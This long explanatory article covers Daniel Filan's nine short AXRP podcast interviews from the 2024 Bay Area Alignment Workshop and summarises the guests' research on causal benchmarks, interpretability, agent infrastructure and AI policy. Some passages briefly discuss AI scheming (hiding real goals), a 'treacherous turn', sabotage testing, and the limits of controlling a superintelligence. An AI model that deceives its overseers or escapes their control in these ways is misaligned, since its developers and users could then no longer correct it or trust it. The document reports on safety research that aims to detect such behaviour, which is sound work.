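# AXRP's short workshop episodes: Daniel Filan's interviews at the 2024 Bay Area Alignment Workshop

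## The podcast, the workshop and how the short episodes were made

Daniel Filan hosts AXRP (pronounced "axe-urp"), the AI X-risk Research Podcast, where he interviews researchers about their work and how it might reduce existential risk from artificial intelligence. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's future potential. Ordinary episodes last one to two and a half hours, but between November 2024 and March 2025 he also published nine short ones, numbered 38.0 to 38.8, each with a different guest. He recorded them in October 2024 at the Bay Area Alignment Workshop, a two-day event in Santa Cruz, California. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research and runs a series of such workshops, organised the event.

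### A podcast about papers

Filan started AXRP in December 2020, when he was a PhD candidate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. In his launch post, *Announcing AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2020), he described a simple format in which he would interview a researcher about a paper they had written, its ideas and why they matter. The first three guests were Adam Gleave, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch, all CHAI researchers, as CHAI noted in *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021). By the time of the workshop, Filan worked for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and had published 38 interviews.

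Each interview has a transcript at axrp.net, with timestamps and a heading for every topic. In *About*, Filan credits Amber Dawn Ace with helping with transcripts since August 2022 and Kate Brunotts with editing since October 2024, when she took over from Jack Garrett. The workshop interviews must have been among the first that Brunotts edited.

### The workshop

The workshop took place on 24 and 25 October 2024. In FAR.AI's own report, *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024*, Tan (2024) counts 160 participants from universities, companies, governments and nonprofits. The main themes were evaluation (testing what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are), robustness (whether a system holds up under attack), interpretability (explaining a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings) and governance. Anca Dragan, who directed AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave the opening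 talk. She spoke about advanced systems that pursue the wrong goals because the reward model, which scores behaviour during training, is flawed. Later talks covered subjects as varied as Chinese AI regulation and the use of debates between AI systems to help human judges. Both days had lightning talks, and the evenings had open discussions, including a post-mortem of SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed the month before. Tan writes as the organiser and reports nothing critical, but an organiser can be expected to get the dates, headcount and list of talks right.

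Tan names about thirty speakers. Several had already given Filan a full-length interview, including Beth Barnes, Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper, Alex Turner and Gleave, who was AXRP's first guest and had since founded FAR.AI. The short episodes don't represent the official programme well, since only one of the nine people Filan interviewed at the workshop, David Duvenaud, is on Tan's list. He gave a lightning talk on the second day.

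The short episodes may be a better guide to what went on around the workshop's programme. Filan (2025) asked Anthony Aguirre how he was finding the workshop, and Aguirre replied that these events are usually less about the programme than about the gathering itself and "who you can corner in various breaks". Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The institute had organised earlier conferences that Filan, who had been to one, called the precursors of the alignment workshops.

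### From a booked slot to a released episode

Filan recorded the short episodes in booked time slots. In *38.0*, he stops his conversation with Zhijing Jin, who studies language models, after about twenty-one minutes because they are "about at the end of the window I booked". Jin had only just given the main result of her latest experiment. She had come to the interview from a session on governance and a string of one-to-one meetings. Other interviews took place at different times over the two days. Erik Jenner, a PhD student at CHAI, had heard only a few talks when Filan (2024) interviewed him in *38.3*, which suggests that it was the first day. In *38.2*, Filan says it is the start of day two as he sits down with Jesse Hoogland, the head of a research organisation called Timaeus. Hoogland's episode came out before Jenner's, so Filan did not release the interviews in the order he recorded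 them.

Each episode opens with a standard introduction of about twenty seconds. Filan says that this is one of a series of short interviews from the workshop, mentions the links and the transcript, and asks for support on Patreon, a site through which listeners can fund the show. The wording, including three uses of "as usual", hardly varies between episodes. He refers to interviews he has "been conducting" and ends with "let's continue to the interview", so he probably recorded the introduction separately and reused it.

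Next the guests say who they are, and Filan asks how they are finding the workshop. Jin got this question 35 seconds in, and Aguirre after nearly seven minutes. Most answers are polite and brief. Joel Lehman, a machine learning researcher, told Filan (2025) that there were nice people, interesting ideas and old friends. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI admitted to Filan (2024), in *38.1*, that he would really have liked to relax or get other work done, but said that talking to people about their research was helping his own. Hoogland's highlight was a small discussion in which Dragan explained the "Shoggoth" meme "in extreme detail" to Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning. The meme is a cartoon of a language model as a monster behind a friendly mask.

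The rest of the time goes to one or two pieces of work. Jenner's interview covers a single paper about a chess-playing neural network, making it a short version of AXRP's original format. Jin's covers two lines of research, and Duvenaud's covers a paper on testing AI models for sabotage and a broader worry about society after human-level AI. The interviews with Aguirre and the journalist Shakeel Hashim are mostly about what their organisations do, and neither centres on a paper. Filan's preparation also varied. He knew Jenner's paper well enough to bring up a caveat that he thought might have been in a footnote. In Aguirre's interview, he brought up a position paper on provably safe AI and then said he had not read it.

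Filan usually asks for the title of any relevant reading so that listeners can search for it, though he did not always get a clear answer. Lehman guessed, correctly, at the title of an essay he had co-written. Hoogland could recall only part of the title of a blog post by two other researchers, though he was sure it included "Hackathon". Jin named the conferences where her papers had appeared but not the papers' titles. The show notes fill most of these gaps. The notes in Filan's *AXRP* feed give the titles of both of Jin's papers and correct a mistake Hoogland made when giving the title of his own paper from memory.

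According to the closing credits, Brunotts edited the episodes, Ace helped with transcription, and Garrett composed the opening and closing themes. The credits also list the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk, and the show's patrons as financial supporters. The first episode appeared on 14 November 2024, almost three weeks after the workshop ended, and the last on 1 March 2025.

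Some remarks were out of date by the time the episodes came out. In an episode released on 27 November, Hoogland looks forward to a safety forum in Australia that is "only two weeks" away, at the start of November. Jin uses the choice between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump as an example of a causal question still to be settled, but her episode came out nine days after the election. In *38.4*, the interview with Hashim, Filan (2025) bets that the *New York Times* has not run a big column in the past month on whether Harris or Trump would be better for avoiding an AI catastrophe. A bracketed note in the transcript adds that one appeared a few days after the recording. The delay could also be useful. Jenner mentions some small follow-up experiments by other people, and by December Filan could link to a more developed version of that work.

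### Dates, lengths and numbers

| No. | Guest | Subject | Released | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38.0 | Zhijing Jin | Causal reasoning in language models; groups of AI agents | 14 November 2024 | about 22 min |
| 38.1 | Alan Chan | Infrastructure for AI agents | 16 November 2024 | about 25 min |
| 38.2 | Jesse Hoogland | Singular learning theory, a statistical theory applied to neural networks | 27 November 2024 | about 18 min |
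| 38.3 | Erik Jenner | Look-ahead in a chess-playing network | 12 December 2024 | about 23 min |
| 38.4 | Shakeel Hashim | AI journalism | 5 January 2025 | about 24 min |
| 38.5 | Adrià Garriga-Alonso | Detecting hidden long-term plans in AI systems | 20 January 2025 | over 20 min |
| 38.6 | Joel Lehman | Positive visions of AI | 24 January 2025 | about 15 min |
| 38.7 | Anthony Aguirre | The Future of Life Institute | 9 February 2025 | about 22 min |
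| 38.8 | David Duvenaud | Sabotage tests for AI models; society after human-level AI | 1 March 2025 | about 21 min |

Podcast apps list the lengths of two of these episodes. AXRP's *38.1* (2024) is 25 minutes long, and Duvenaud's interview is 20 minutes 42 seconds in the Moon FM listing of Filan's *AXRP*. Most of the other lengths in the table are estimated by adding half a minute to the time when the credits start in the transcript. Garriga-Alonso's last topic begins at 19:44, so his episode must be longer than 20 minutes.

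The ten full-length episodes that followed, numbers 40 to 49, average about two hours and ten minutes, roughly six times as long as the workshop interviews. The shortest, with Samuel Albanie of Google DeepMind, lasts an hour and a quarter. The longest, with the law professor Peter Salib, lasts three hours and 21 minutes, about as long as all nine workshop interviews combined.

Filan had already covered singular learning theory in May 2024 with the mathematician Daniel Murfet, in an interview whose last topic starts two and a half hours in. Hoogland's interview lasts 18 minutes, and Filan began it by referring listeners to the Murfet episode for background. Lehman's whole interview is no longer than the opening discussion of a single paper in episode 39. In that episode, Filan and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, talk for fifteen minutes before they turn to whether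 the paper's experiments model the right thing.

Episode 39 also breaks up the numbering. It came out on 1 December 2024, after 38.2 and before 38.3, so sorting the feed by number doesn't give the order of release. The list goes straight from 37 to 38.0. Filan had used a decimal before the workshop series, for episode 7.5, a 2021 interview with Ajeya Cotra about forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. Hubinger's was the only full-length interview he released between episode 37 in early October 2024 and episode 40 in late March 2025, so the short episodes made up most of the show in that period.

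Filan does not explain in the standard introduction or the show notes why he chose the short format. He comes closest when he tells Hashim that people in AI safety say many things in conversation that nobody has written down, and that "if you can record it that's great". But he was responding to Hashim's account of his newsletter, and the remark is equally a reason to record a three-hour interview.

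Filan has not released any more episodes like these nine so far. His list at the end of June 2026 had no decimal-numbered episodes after 38.8, and the show notes for episodes 40 to 49 don't mention any conference recordings. In July 2026 the newest episode was still number 49, a two-and-a-half-hour conversation about game theory from that February.

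## The interviews about experiments on AI models: Jin, Hoogland, Jenner and Garriga-Alonso

Four of the nine guests run experiments on AI models. Jin mostly gives language models problems and records how well they do. Hoogland, Jenner and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, then a research scientist at FAR.AI, look inside simpler networks to find out how they work. The results discussed in these episodes date from 2023 and 2024, and the language models Jin tested are now several generations old.

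### Inferring causes from correlations

Jin sees two uses for causal inference in AI safety. Researchers can use it to find out what inside a model produces a given behaviour and to test whether a model understands what its own actions would cause. In *Zhijing Jin on LLMs, Causality, and Multi-Agent Systems*, Filan asked what the causal framing adds, since most AI researchers would just estimate the probability of each outcome given each action. Jin replied that most available data is observational, while a decision depends on what an intervention would do. For example, if doctors give a drug to the sickest patients, hospital records might show that patients on it die more often. A model could learn the probability of death for those patients perfectly and still give bad advice about whether to prescribe the drug.

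*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark for this skill. Each question describes a closed system of two to six variables, lists which of them correlate and which are independent, and asks whether a causal claim follows. The variables are only letters, so a model can't rely on what it has read about real cases such as smoking and cancer.

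Suppose that A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. Does A directly cause C? The only possible links are between A and C and between B and C. A and B would correlate if C caused both, or if one of them caused C and C caused the other. They don't correlate, so A and B must both cause C, and the answer is yes. Now suppose instead that A and B do correlate, but are independent once C is held fixed. Three structures fit: A causes C, which causes B; B causes C, which causes A; or C causes both. A causes C in only one of them, so the claim doesn't follow. The correct answer is "yes" only when the claim holds in every causal structure that fits the correlations.

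About 85% of the correct answers in the test set are "no", so a model can be right about 85% of the time by always saying no. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of the true "yes" cases that it finds. GPT-4 scored 29.08, against 20.38 for random guessing. The best of the 17 models, the much smaller BART MNLI, scored 33.38. Further training on Corr2Cause questions raised another model, RoBERTa-Large MNLI, to 94.74. Much of what it learned was evidently the phrasing, because its score dropped to 55.45 when the researchers reworded the causal claims and to 67.87 when they renamed the variables.

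Jin told Filan that off-the-shelf models, including some of the latest GPT models, were "maybe only marginally above random". But the newest GPT model in the paper was the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, soon did far better. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) got an F1 of 66.28 from OpenAI's o3-mini with a single prompt, and 83.83 when they split the task into four prompts, one for each stage of a standard algorithm for working out causes. The prompts account for some of the improvement, since even the single prompt set out the algorithm's steps, which GPT-4 had not been given.

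Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that the failure is fundamental. They consider models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, and prove that the gap between the scores of two answers is at most Bκ√(2δ), where B limits the size of the weights, κ limits the size of the features, and δ measures how far apart the two answers are. As causal graphs grow, the right and wrong answers become more alike, so δ shrinks and the gap closes. The proof applies to real models only if they behave this way. o3-mini's score doesn't refute it, because Corr2Cause only goes up to six variables, but Roy and Parbhoo's evidence that prompted models fail in practice is the old GPT-4 score. One of their illustrations is also wrong. They say that a chain (A causes C, which causes B) and a fork (C causes both) need opposite answers,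 but the two imply the same correlations, so they get the same answer under Corr2Cause's rules.

A study of CLADDER, another causal benchmark that Jin helped to create, gives a better reason for caution. Recent models regularly score over 90% on CLADDER. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features of the questions, and it reached 87%. For some types of question, comparing the first two probabilities in the text almost always gives the answer. When the researchers deleted the background conditions and the description of the causal graph, the scores of five leading language models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned these patterns from CLADDER data in their training. The deletion test doesn't quite establish that,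 since a model that could reason causally might also compare the two numbers if it had no other information. Their other finding is stronger evidence: models with high CLADDER scores did no better than chance on a similar benchmark called CounterBench. Corr2Cause has also been public since 2023, so exposure to it in training may have raised o3-mini's score too.

Filan also asked whether bad results on Corr2Cause predicted other weaknesses. Jin complained that chatbots answer an important question with a list of five factors and never identify the problem, and Filan took this to mean that models might struggle with "diagnosing and fixing things in the messy real world". That looks less likely now. *CausalDS* (2026) is a benchmark of causal reasoning for AI agents that do data science. In one of its rankings, GPT-6 came first with a pass rate of 96.1%, and the next three models all scored below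 80%.

### Agents sharing a resource

Jin's second experiment was about groups. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), she and her co-authors introduced GovSim, a simulated village whose inhabitants live off a common resource. The *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that the five agents all run on the same language model. The simulation has three versions: a lake with fish, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. Every month the agents decide how much to take, hold a meeting like a town hall where they can accuse the greedy or agree on rules, then reflect and plan for the next month.

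*Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses a version of GovSim without the meetings, gives the rules. The pool holds at most 100 units, whatever remains after the harvest doubles up to that limit, and the resource collapses if it falls below 5. If five agents take 10 units each, they leave 50, which grows back to 100, and they can keep this up all year. If they take 15 each, they leave 25, which grows to only 50. When they try to take another 75 the next month, the resource collapses.

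Most models failed, and the best survival rate was below 54%. Jin told Filan that many models had a rate of zero because they used up the resource early. She said these included models whose makers advertise their safety training, among them many of Anthropic's. Filan replied, "Seems bad", but his booked time ran out, so he never asked whether the agents were greedy or just failed to foresee the result.

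It seems to have been mostly the latter. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a later study of AI agents with unequal power, attributes most of the GovSim failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of harvesting. The GovSim researchers also gave agents a hint about what would happen to the resource if everyone took more than a certain amount.

Earlier in the interview, Jin had said that to behave safely, an AI must first work out the consequences of each possible action and then use a moral module or a reward model to choose between them. On this view, the GovSim agents mostly failed at the first step, and better reasoning may not fix the second. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* also describes a 2025 experiment, SanctSim, in which agents could pay to punish those who didn't contribute to a common fund. Reasoning models opted out of the punishment system and contributed less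 than their share more often than other models did, leaving themselves and the group worse off.

### Causes inside a network

Jin also uses causal inference to explain what happens inside a model, and Filan's hardest question to her was how it could apply there. As he remembered it, causal inference depends on randomness, and researchers check which variables correlate and work out the causes from there. But a neural network is deterministic, and if everything is deterministic, he said, then "everything is perfectly correlated in some sense".

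Jin answered with a comparison to neuroscience. Scientists can watch which neurons are active while someone does a task, but that only shows correlation, and their causal evidence has usually come from patients with brain damage. With a neural network, researchers can deliberately damage parts of it. The simplest method is ablation, in which they set a neuron to a fixed value and see what changes. Mediation analysis switches parts of the network between a normal state and an altered one to find out which part causes the change in its output. Causal abstraction matches groups of neurons to the steps of a simpler program that might describe what the network computes.

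This is a good answer, although Jin didn't explain why. Randomness matters when a researcher can only observe. A researcher who can change one neuron and rerun the same input sees the effect directly, and determinism helps because nothing else differs between the two runs. The research discussed in the interviews with Hoogland and Jenner relies on experiments of this kind.

### The local learning coefficient

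Hoogland's field, singular learning theory, starts from the shape of the loss landscape, which is how a network's loss varies with its weights. The loss measures how badly the network predicts its data, and the weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Hoogland's main tool, the local learning coefficient, measures how much room there is around a trained network's weights before the loss gets noticeably worse. The nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the coefficient.

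For example, if a network has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss stays within ε of its minimum as long as w lies between −√ε and √ε. The length of that region is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near its minimum and λ is 1/4. Making ε 16 times smaller shrinks the first region 4-fold and the second only 2-fold. With d weights that each add their own square to the loss, λ is d/2, which is why Hoogland says the coefficient can be seen as a kind of effective dimensionality, though he considers it richer than that. The coefficient also measures complexity, because each time ε halves, it takes λ more bits to specify where in the original region the weights have to be.

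In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, he told Filan that the coefficient seems to track memorisation. His team had found that it was higher for attention heads, the components that move information between words, that had memorised more short word patterns. The paper they discussed adds two refinements: measuring the loss on data different from the training data, and freezing most of the weights to measure the coefficient for the rest, such as those in a single head.

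The team tried both on small language models with two layers of attention heads and nothing else. Heads with different functions had different curves during training, so the researchers could sort them automatically, though Hoogland said many other techniques could probably do this too. Switching the data to computer code was more informative. It raised the coefficient of the induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text, and separated two heads that had looked alike. One of them specialised in punctuation and other syntax.

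Hoogland also claimed that the method had helped discover a new "multigram circuit", which he called "every bit as fundamental as the induction circuit". Filan asked which tool he had applied to what, and whether and how he had used the refined coefficient. Hoogland said that heads in both layers first memorise patterns on their own. Then the coefficient starts to fall in the first layer while it keeps rising in the second, which suggested that information was moving between the layers. The team confirmed this for a handful of patterns. Ablations then showed that certain second-layer heads had come to depend on the output of first-layer heads to match nested brackets and quotation marks.

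So the researchers used the coefficient to decide where to look, and their evidence for the circuit came mostly from more ordinary methods. Hoogland admitted that they still didn't fully understand the model. Singular learning theory is also a theory of Bayesian statistics, in which learning means updating probabilities over all possible weights, while real networks learn by adjusting their weights in many small steps that reduce error. Hoogland said much of the work in his field is checking whether the theory's predictions hold for real networks. He hopes a better-developed version could one day help detect a model planning a "treacherous turn", where it behaves well until it no longer needs to.

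### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner was also interested in planning, and he had more direct evidence of it. He and his co-authors studied Leela, a chess network that plays very well even when it chooses each move in a single pass, with no separate program to search through possible games. The network might think ahead, as strong human players do, or it might just have extremely good intuitions.

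The researchers would have liked to find a whole search tree inside the network but settled for a broader idea, look-ahead. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner defines this as the network representing specific moves it is likely to make later and using them to choose its current move. The definition doesn't specify how the network does this. It might work backward from a checkmate, or consider several moves and judge each by what could follow.

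They took chess puzzles from a public collection and kept those where the opponent has one obvious reply. If there were two good replies, the network's next move would depend on which one the opponent chose, and the researchers wouldn't know what to look for. They then trained a small model, called a probe, to predict the future move from the network's internal activity. Filan raised the usual worry that with so much data to draw on, "maybe you can probe for anything". Jenner said that they had trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights as a baseline, and that the probe's accuracy on the real network rose from layer to layer. Still, he would worry about any claim that rested on the probe alone. Subtracting the direction the probe had found often hurt the network's play, but so did random changes.

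His stronger evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't use the probe. Leela keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could take one square's activations from a run on an altered position and insert them into a normal run. Some squares were bound to matter because of how the network is built. Among the rest, the most important was the square where the network's own next move would land after the opponent's reply. On average, replacing that square's activations did more damage than replacing those of whichever other square mattered most in each position.

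They also found an attention head that seems to carry information back from this square to the one where the current move lands. Zeroing the single number that controls this connection had a large effect, while zeroing all the other numbers in the head, or a random other head, had little. In puzzles where small interventions like these worked, the probability the network gave to its best move often fell from 50% or 60% to about 10%.

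Filan asked how big such an effect has to be before readers should believe the explanation. Jenner said that the effects were large but inconsistent, and that some puzzles showed almost none even after all the filtering. He thought he could explain many of these cases but added that "maybe that shouldn't convince readers". He guessed that the network always looks ahead to some extent, and that in some positions simpler rules of thumb are enough to find the move. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to disprove, because a puzzle with no effect no longer counts against it. There is good evidence that look-ahead matters in many of the chosen puzzles, but much less evidence about how often Leela uses it in ordinary play.

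An unpublished test came closer to showing how the network compares lines of play. Filan asked what would happen if there were two routes to checkmate and the researchers blocked one. Jenner had briefly tried something similar on a few puzzles. The network still evaluated the position as winning with one route blocked, but not with both blocked. He hadn't found a good way to test this on many puzzles, so the paper doesn't include it.

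Jenner said that in hindsight the research's impact on existential risk was "probably not that amazing". He had hoped for a general way to tell whether a model plans internally, but chess is an unusually clean case, and he suspected that planning in a language model would look quite different.

### Planning in Sokoban

Garriga-Alonso's interview, AXRP's *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming* (2025), is about scheming, a more worrying kind of planning in which an AI would hide its real goals while working towards them. This would require long-term plans. Garriga-Alonso had been studying what plans look like inside a network small enough to analyse in detail. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

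*Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) reports that the network has only 1.29 million parameters and is recurrent, meaning that it carries a memory from each step to the next. It is a copy of one that another team trained in 2019. That team had noticed that their network solved more levels if they gave it extra time to compute by showing it the opening position several times before it could move.

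Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that the network also creates its own thinking time. It often walks around without making progress at the start of a level, even though it loses points for every step, and it does this less when the researchers provide thinking time. In *Pacing outside the box*, they report that it finds a solution during that time and carries it out straight away. The benefit of extra time appears early in training and later fades on the easier levels, presumably because the network becomes fast enough to solve those without it.

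The researchers called the network a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. This was a strong label because their evidence came entirely from behaviour, and a network could benefit from extra time without containing anything like a plan. The label became easier to defend after Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out the mechanism in *Interpreting learned search*. They compare parts of it to bidirectional search, a classic method that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two meet.

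The updated version of that paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), describes how the network stores its plans in sets of activations called path channels. Each channel covers the whole board and stands for a direction. If the channel for "right" is highly active at a square, the network will push a box to the right when the box reaches that square. The weights that connect these channels encode how a push changes a box's position, so the network can extend a plan from one square to the next.

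This is a much more detailed account than Jenner could give of Leela, where intervening along the probe's directions had worked no better than making random changes. Garriga-Alonso had a similar problem. In a project description on his MATS mentor page, *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, he writes that the directions his team found by hand in the Sokoban network had much more causal effect than those they got from probes. He attributes this to correlations between concepts, because a probe can pick up something that merely tends to accompany the plan. He proposes using the Sokoban network, where the right directions are already known, to develop probes that find the causal ones.

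## The interviews about AI in society: Chan, Hashim, Lehman, Aguirre and Duvenaud

The other five guests talked mostly about the websites AI systems use, legal and press oversight of their developers, and the people who come to depend on them. Several also doubted that doing what users ask is enough to make AI good for society.

### Rules of the road for AI agents

Chan works on agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems outside an AI agent that shape how it deals with the rest of the world. AI agents take actions, such as sending emails or buying things, as well as answering questions. In *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, Filan asked why this approach would appeal to people with a wider range of beliefs than changing the agents themselves would. Chan didn't claim it was more robust. He thought developers should still train agents to behave well, but competition might lead some to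 skip this, and good behaviour in training might not carry over to new situations. Similarly, driving lessons matter for road safety, but some places also build roundabouts because even good drivers make mistakes.

Filan extended the comparison, suggesting that road safety measures do three things. Bright lane markings make the situation clear to drivers, speed bumps physically stop them from going too fast, and licence plates identify those who break the rules. Chan liked this and looked for equivalents for AI agents. To make the situation clear, someone could give an agent the relevant laws before each transaction. Filan added that it might need to know if the other party had terrible reviews. Rate limits, which already protect websites from floods of automated requests, would work like speed bumps. So would giving an agent a few well-tested functions instead of full control of a computer.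 Agents could also have IDs, which would serve as licence plates.

Chan said that identification works even if an agent is bad, because other agents can refuse to deal with it. Filan didn't press him on this, but refusal works only if most honest agents have IDs. Otherwise, a shop that turned away anonymous agents could lose most of its customers.

Chan was unsure what to prioritise, so he looked for easy wins and measures that people could scale up or down as evidence came in. He thought IDs met both conditions. The EU's AI Act already requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. A basic ID would show only that an agent was at work. If agents often got around their restrictions, the ID could also name a responsible user and list the agent's tools. Filan asked for an example of a measure that couldn't easily be scaled up or down, and Chan described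 a switch that would let a single actor shut down any agent by its ID. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to build it into their agents, it would be hard to remove, and a government might misuse it.

Yet Chan had earlier given an "off switch" as an example of useful infrastructure, for tracing a worm (a malicious message that spreads from agent to agent) and taking it off the internet. His idea of separate channels would give some of the same protection with less risk of abuse. Airbnb, for instance, could run one interface for agents and another for people. If a worm spread among the agents, Airbnb could close the agent interface while people kept using theirs.

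The paper Chan was finishing at the time, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), came out three months later. It includes a function that Filan's scheme lacked, repairing harm after it happens. Rollbacks, for example, would undo an agent's actions, as a bank voids a fraudulent payment. Users might then supervise their agents less carefully, so Chan and colleagues suggest making users pay part of the cost, as insurers do. They also acknowledge that IDs could help attackers choose targets, and that linking agents to people could discourage whistleblowers. One solution might be a trusted intermediary that holds users' identities and reveals them only when necessary. The paper was later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

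Governments and standards groups have since begun discussing IDs for AI agents. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said that the government still had no unified way to identify agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a series of posts on the subject, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The subject also came up repeatedly at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. After the meeting, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone wants to identify agents and what this would mean for the people the agents act for. Chan was right that IDs would be widely acceptable, but they haven't been easy to put in place.

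Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that an ID shows who an agent is but not whether to give it access. Chan and colleagues propose attaching certificates to the ID that make claims about, for example, how the agent handles private data. But the precedent they cite is discouraging. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and one study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

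### Licences, a pause and grants

Aguirre also wants outside checks, but on the companies that make the most powerful AI. The Future of Life Institute funded technical AI safety research as early as 2015 and has since moved further into policy. It worked on the AI Act, testified in the US Congress and, in 2023, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Aguirre told Filan that the letter put the institute more directly at odds with the big companies than its earlier positions had.

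Aguirre mainly proposed a compulsory licence for the most capable systems. Weak or narrow systems would need almost nothing, and the requirements would rise with a system's power. An independent third party would have to carry out or check the safety tests before release. Aguirre pointed out that companies often run such tests already, but said it was unclear what would happen if they found something dangerous. He also wanted to pause work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, until there was a much better system for managing its risks. He said nobody should build superintelligence without very strong guarantees, such as a proof of safety, which is not possible now.

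Aguirre compared licensing to the rules for aeroplanes, cars and drugs, whose makers have to show that their products meet a quantitative safety standard. The comparison is weaker than he made it sound, because engineers can estimate how often an engine will fail, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often an advanced AI will pursue the wrong goal. A licence could still force companies to act on the dangers tests find. Filan asked what a licence would require, but not who would be competent to check the tests or how a country could pause if its rivals didn't.

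Aguirre compared people dealing with a superintelligence to ten kindergartners who bring in a corporate CEO to solve their problems. The CEO knows more and is more persuasive, so the children have no hope of controlling him. This is a good argument against expecting to control a superintelligence, but a CEO who cared about the children might still look after them. Aguirre made a similar distinction on the Clearer Thinking podcast, where he said parents are aligned with their children but not controlled by them. So his case for holding off also depends on his other doubt, about whether anyone knows how to align a superintelligence.

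The institute funds work that Aguirre thinks is important but short of money. This includes fellowships for PhD students in AI safety and work on the security of computing hardware, which he expected to arrive eventually but too late. The institute had also just asked for research proposals on the concentration of power, which he said many people worry about but few study. Its new sister organisation, the Future of Life Foundation, has a staff of two and helps start other groups. One of them, Wise Ancestors, works on the extinction of other species and hopes to preserve some of their genetic data.

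Aguirre also co-founded Metaculus, a forecasting site, partly to help the institute plan. Filan asked how useful it had been, and Aguirre said "surprisingly little". He explained that a decision rarely depends on whether an event is 70% or 80% likely, and that most of the benefit comes from working out exactly what to ask.

Since the workshop, Aguirre has said more about what he would build instead of AGI. His essay *Keep the Future Human* recommends "Tool AI" (Future of Life Institute, *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)*, 2025). In a later series, *A Better Path for AI*, which he discussed on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he argues for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, backed by legal liability and limits on access.

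### Money and belief in AI journalism

Hashim works at Tarbell, a nonprofit that supports AI journalism, and writes a weekly newsletter called Transformer. In *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, he complained that media coverage of AI was underfunded and that most journalists didn't take the possibility of AGI seriously.

Filan found the shortage strange, given that even pig farmers have their own newsletter. Hashim said there was more AI coverage than he would have expected a couple of years earlier, and that several national newspapers had assigned reporters to it. But the news industry was struggling, and AI was changing faster than editors could build a team.

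Hashim thought journalists had good reason to be sceptical, because technologists often make grand claims that turn out to be false. But he believed that many reporters mistook talk of AGI for marketing. People at the workshop had discussed a small but real chance of AGI by the end of 2025. Hashim thought that date unlikely, but he wanted reporters to treat AGI as a hypothetical and work out what it would mean for the economy, politics and the climate.

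Filan said that magazine profiles of people who worry about AI are often sympathetic and present them as sincere and fairly rational, but that these people's ideas hardly affect the rest of the news. Hashim replied that journalists find these beliefs interesting in the same way as other odd beliefs. Filan compared this to a newspaper that might profile Christians who expect the end times, but wouldn't run a column on which presidential candidate would bring the second coming sooner.

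Tarbell teaches early-career journalists about AI and places them in newsrooms. It also supports experienced reporters while they learn a new subject, such as AI in China, and had just started giving grants for longer projects on topics like the harms of AI and AI companies' policy efforts. Filan asked whether the problem was journalists' lack of knowledge, and Hashim thought it was partly that but mainly a lack of funding.

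This doesn't fit well with his other complaint. If most journalists don't believe AGI is possible, more money could pay for more stories that ignore it. Tarbell's teaching and introductions to experts might change their minds, but then its independence matters. Filan didn't ask how reporters stay independent when the organisation that trains or pays them has a view on how seriously they should take AI.

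Transformer tries to cover everything important that happens each week, usually in one sentence per story. Hashim also writes longer pieces on arguments that he thinks specialists have never explained well in public. He and the journalist Garrison Lovely investigated what Hashim called very misleading claims about SB 1047 by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

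### What people want and what they need

Lehman worried that AI would get very good at giving people what they want "but not what we need". He pointed to social media, which he thought had begun with a beautiful aim and may have left people less happy and less connected. Companion chatbots such as Replika could do the same if they say whatever makes users feel good and don't help them connect with anyone else.

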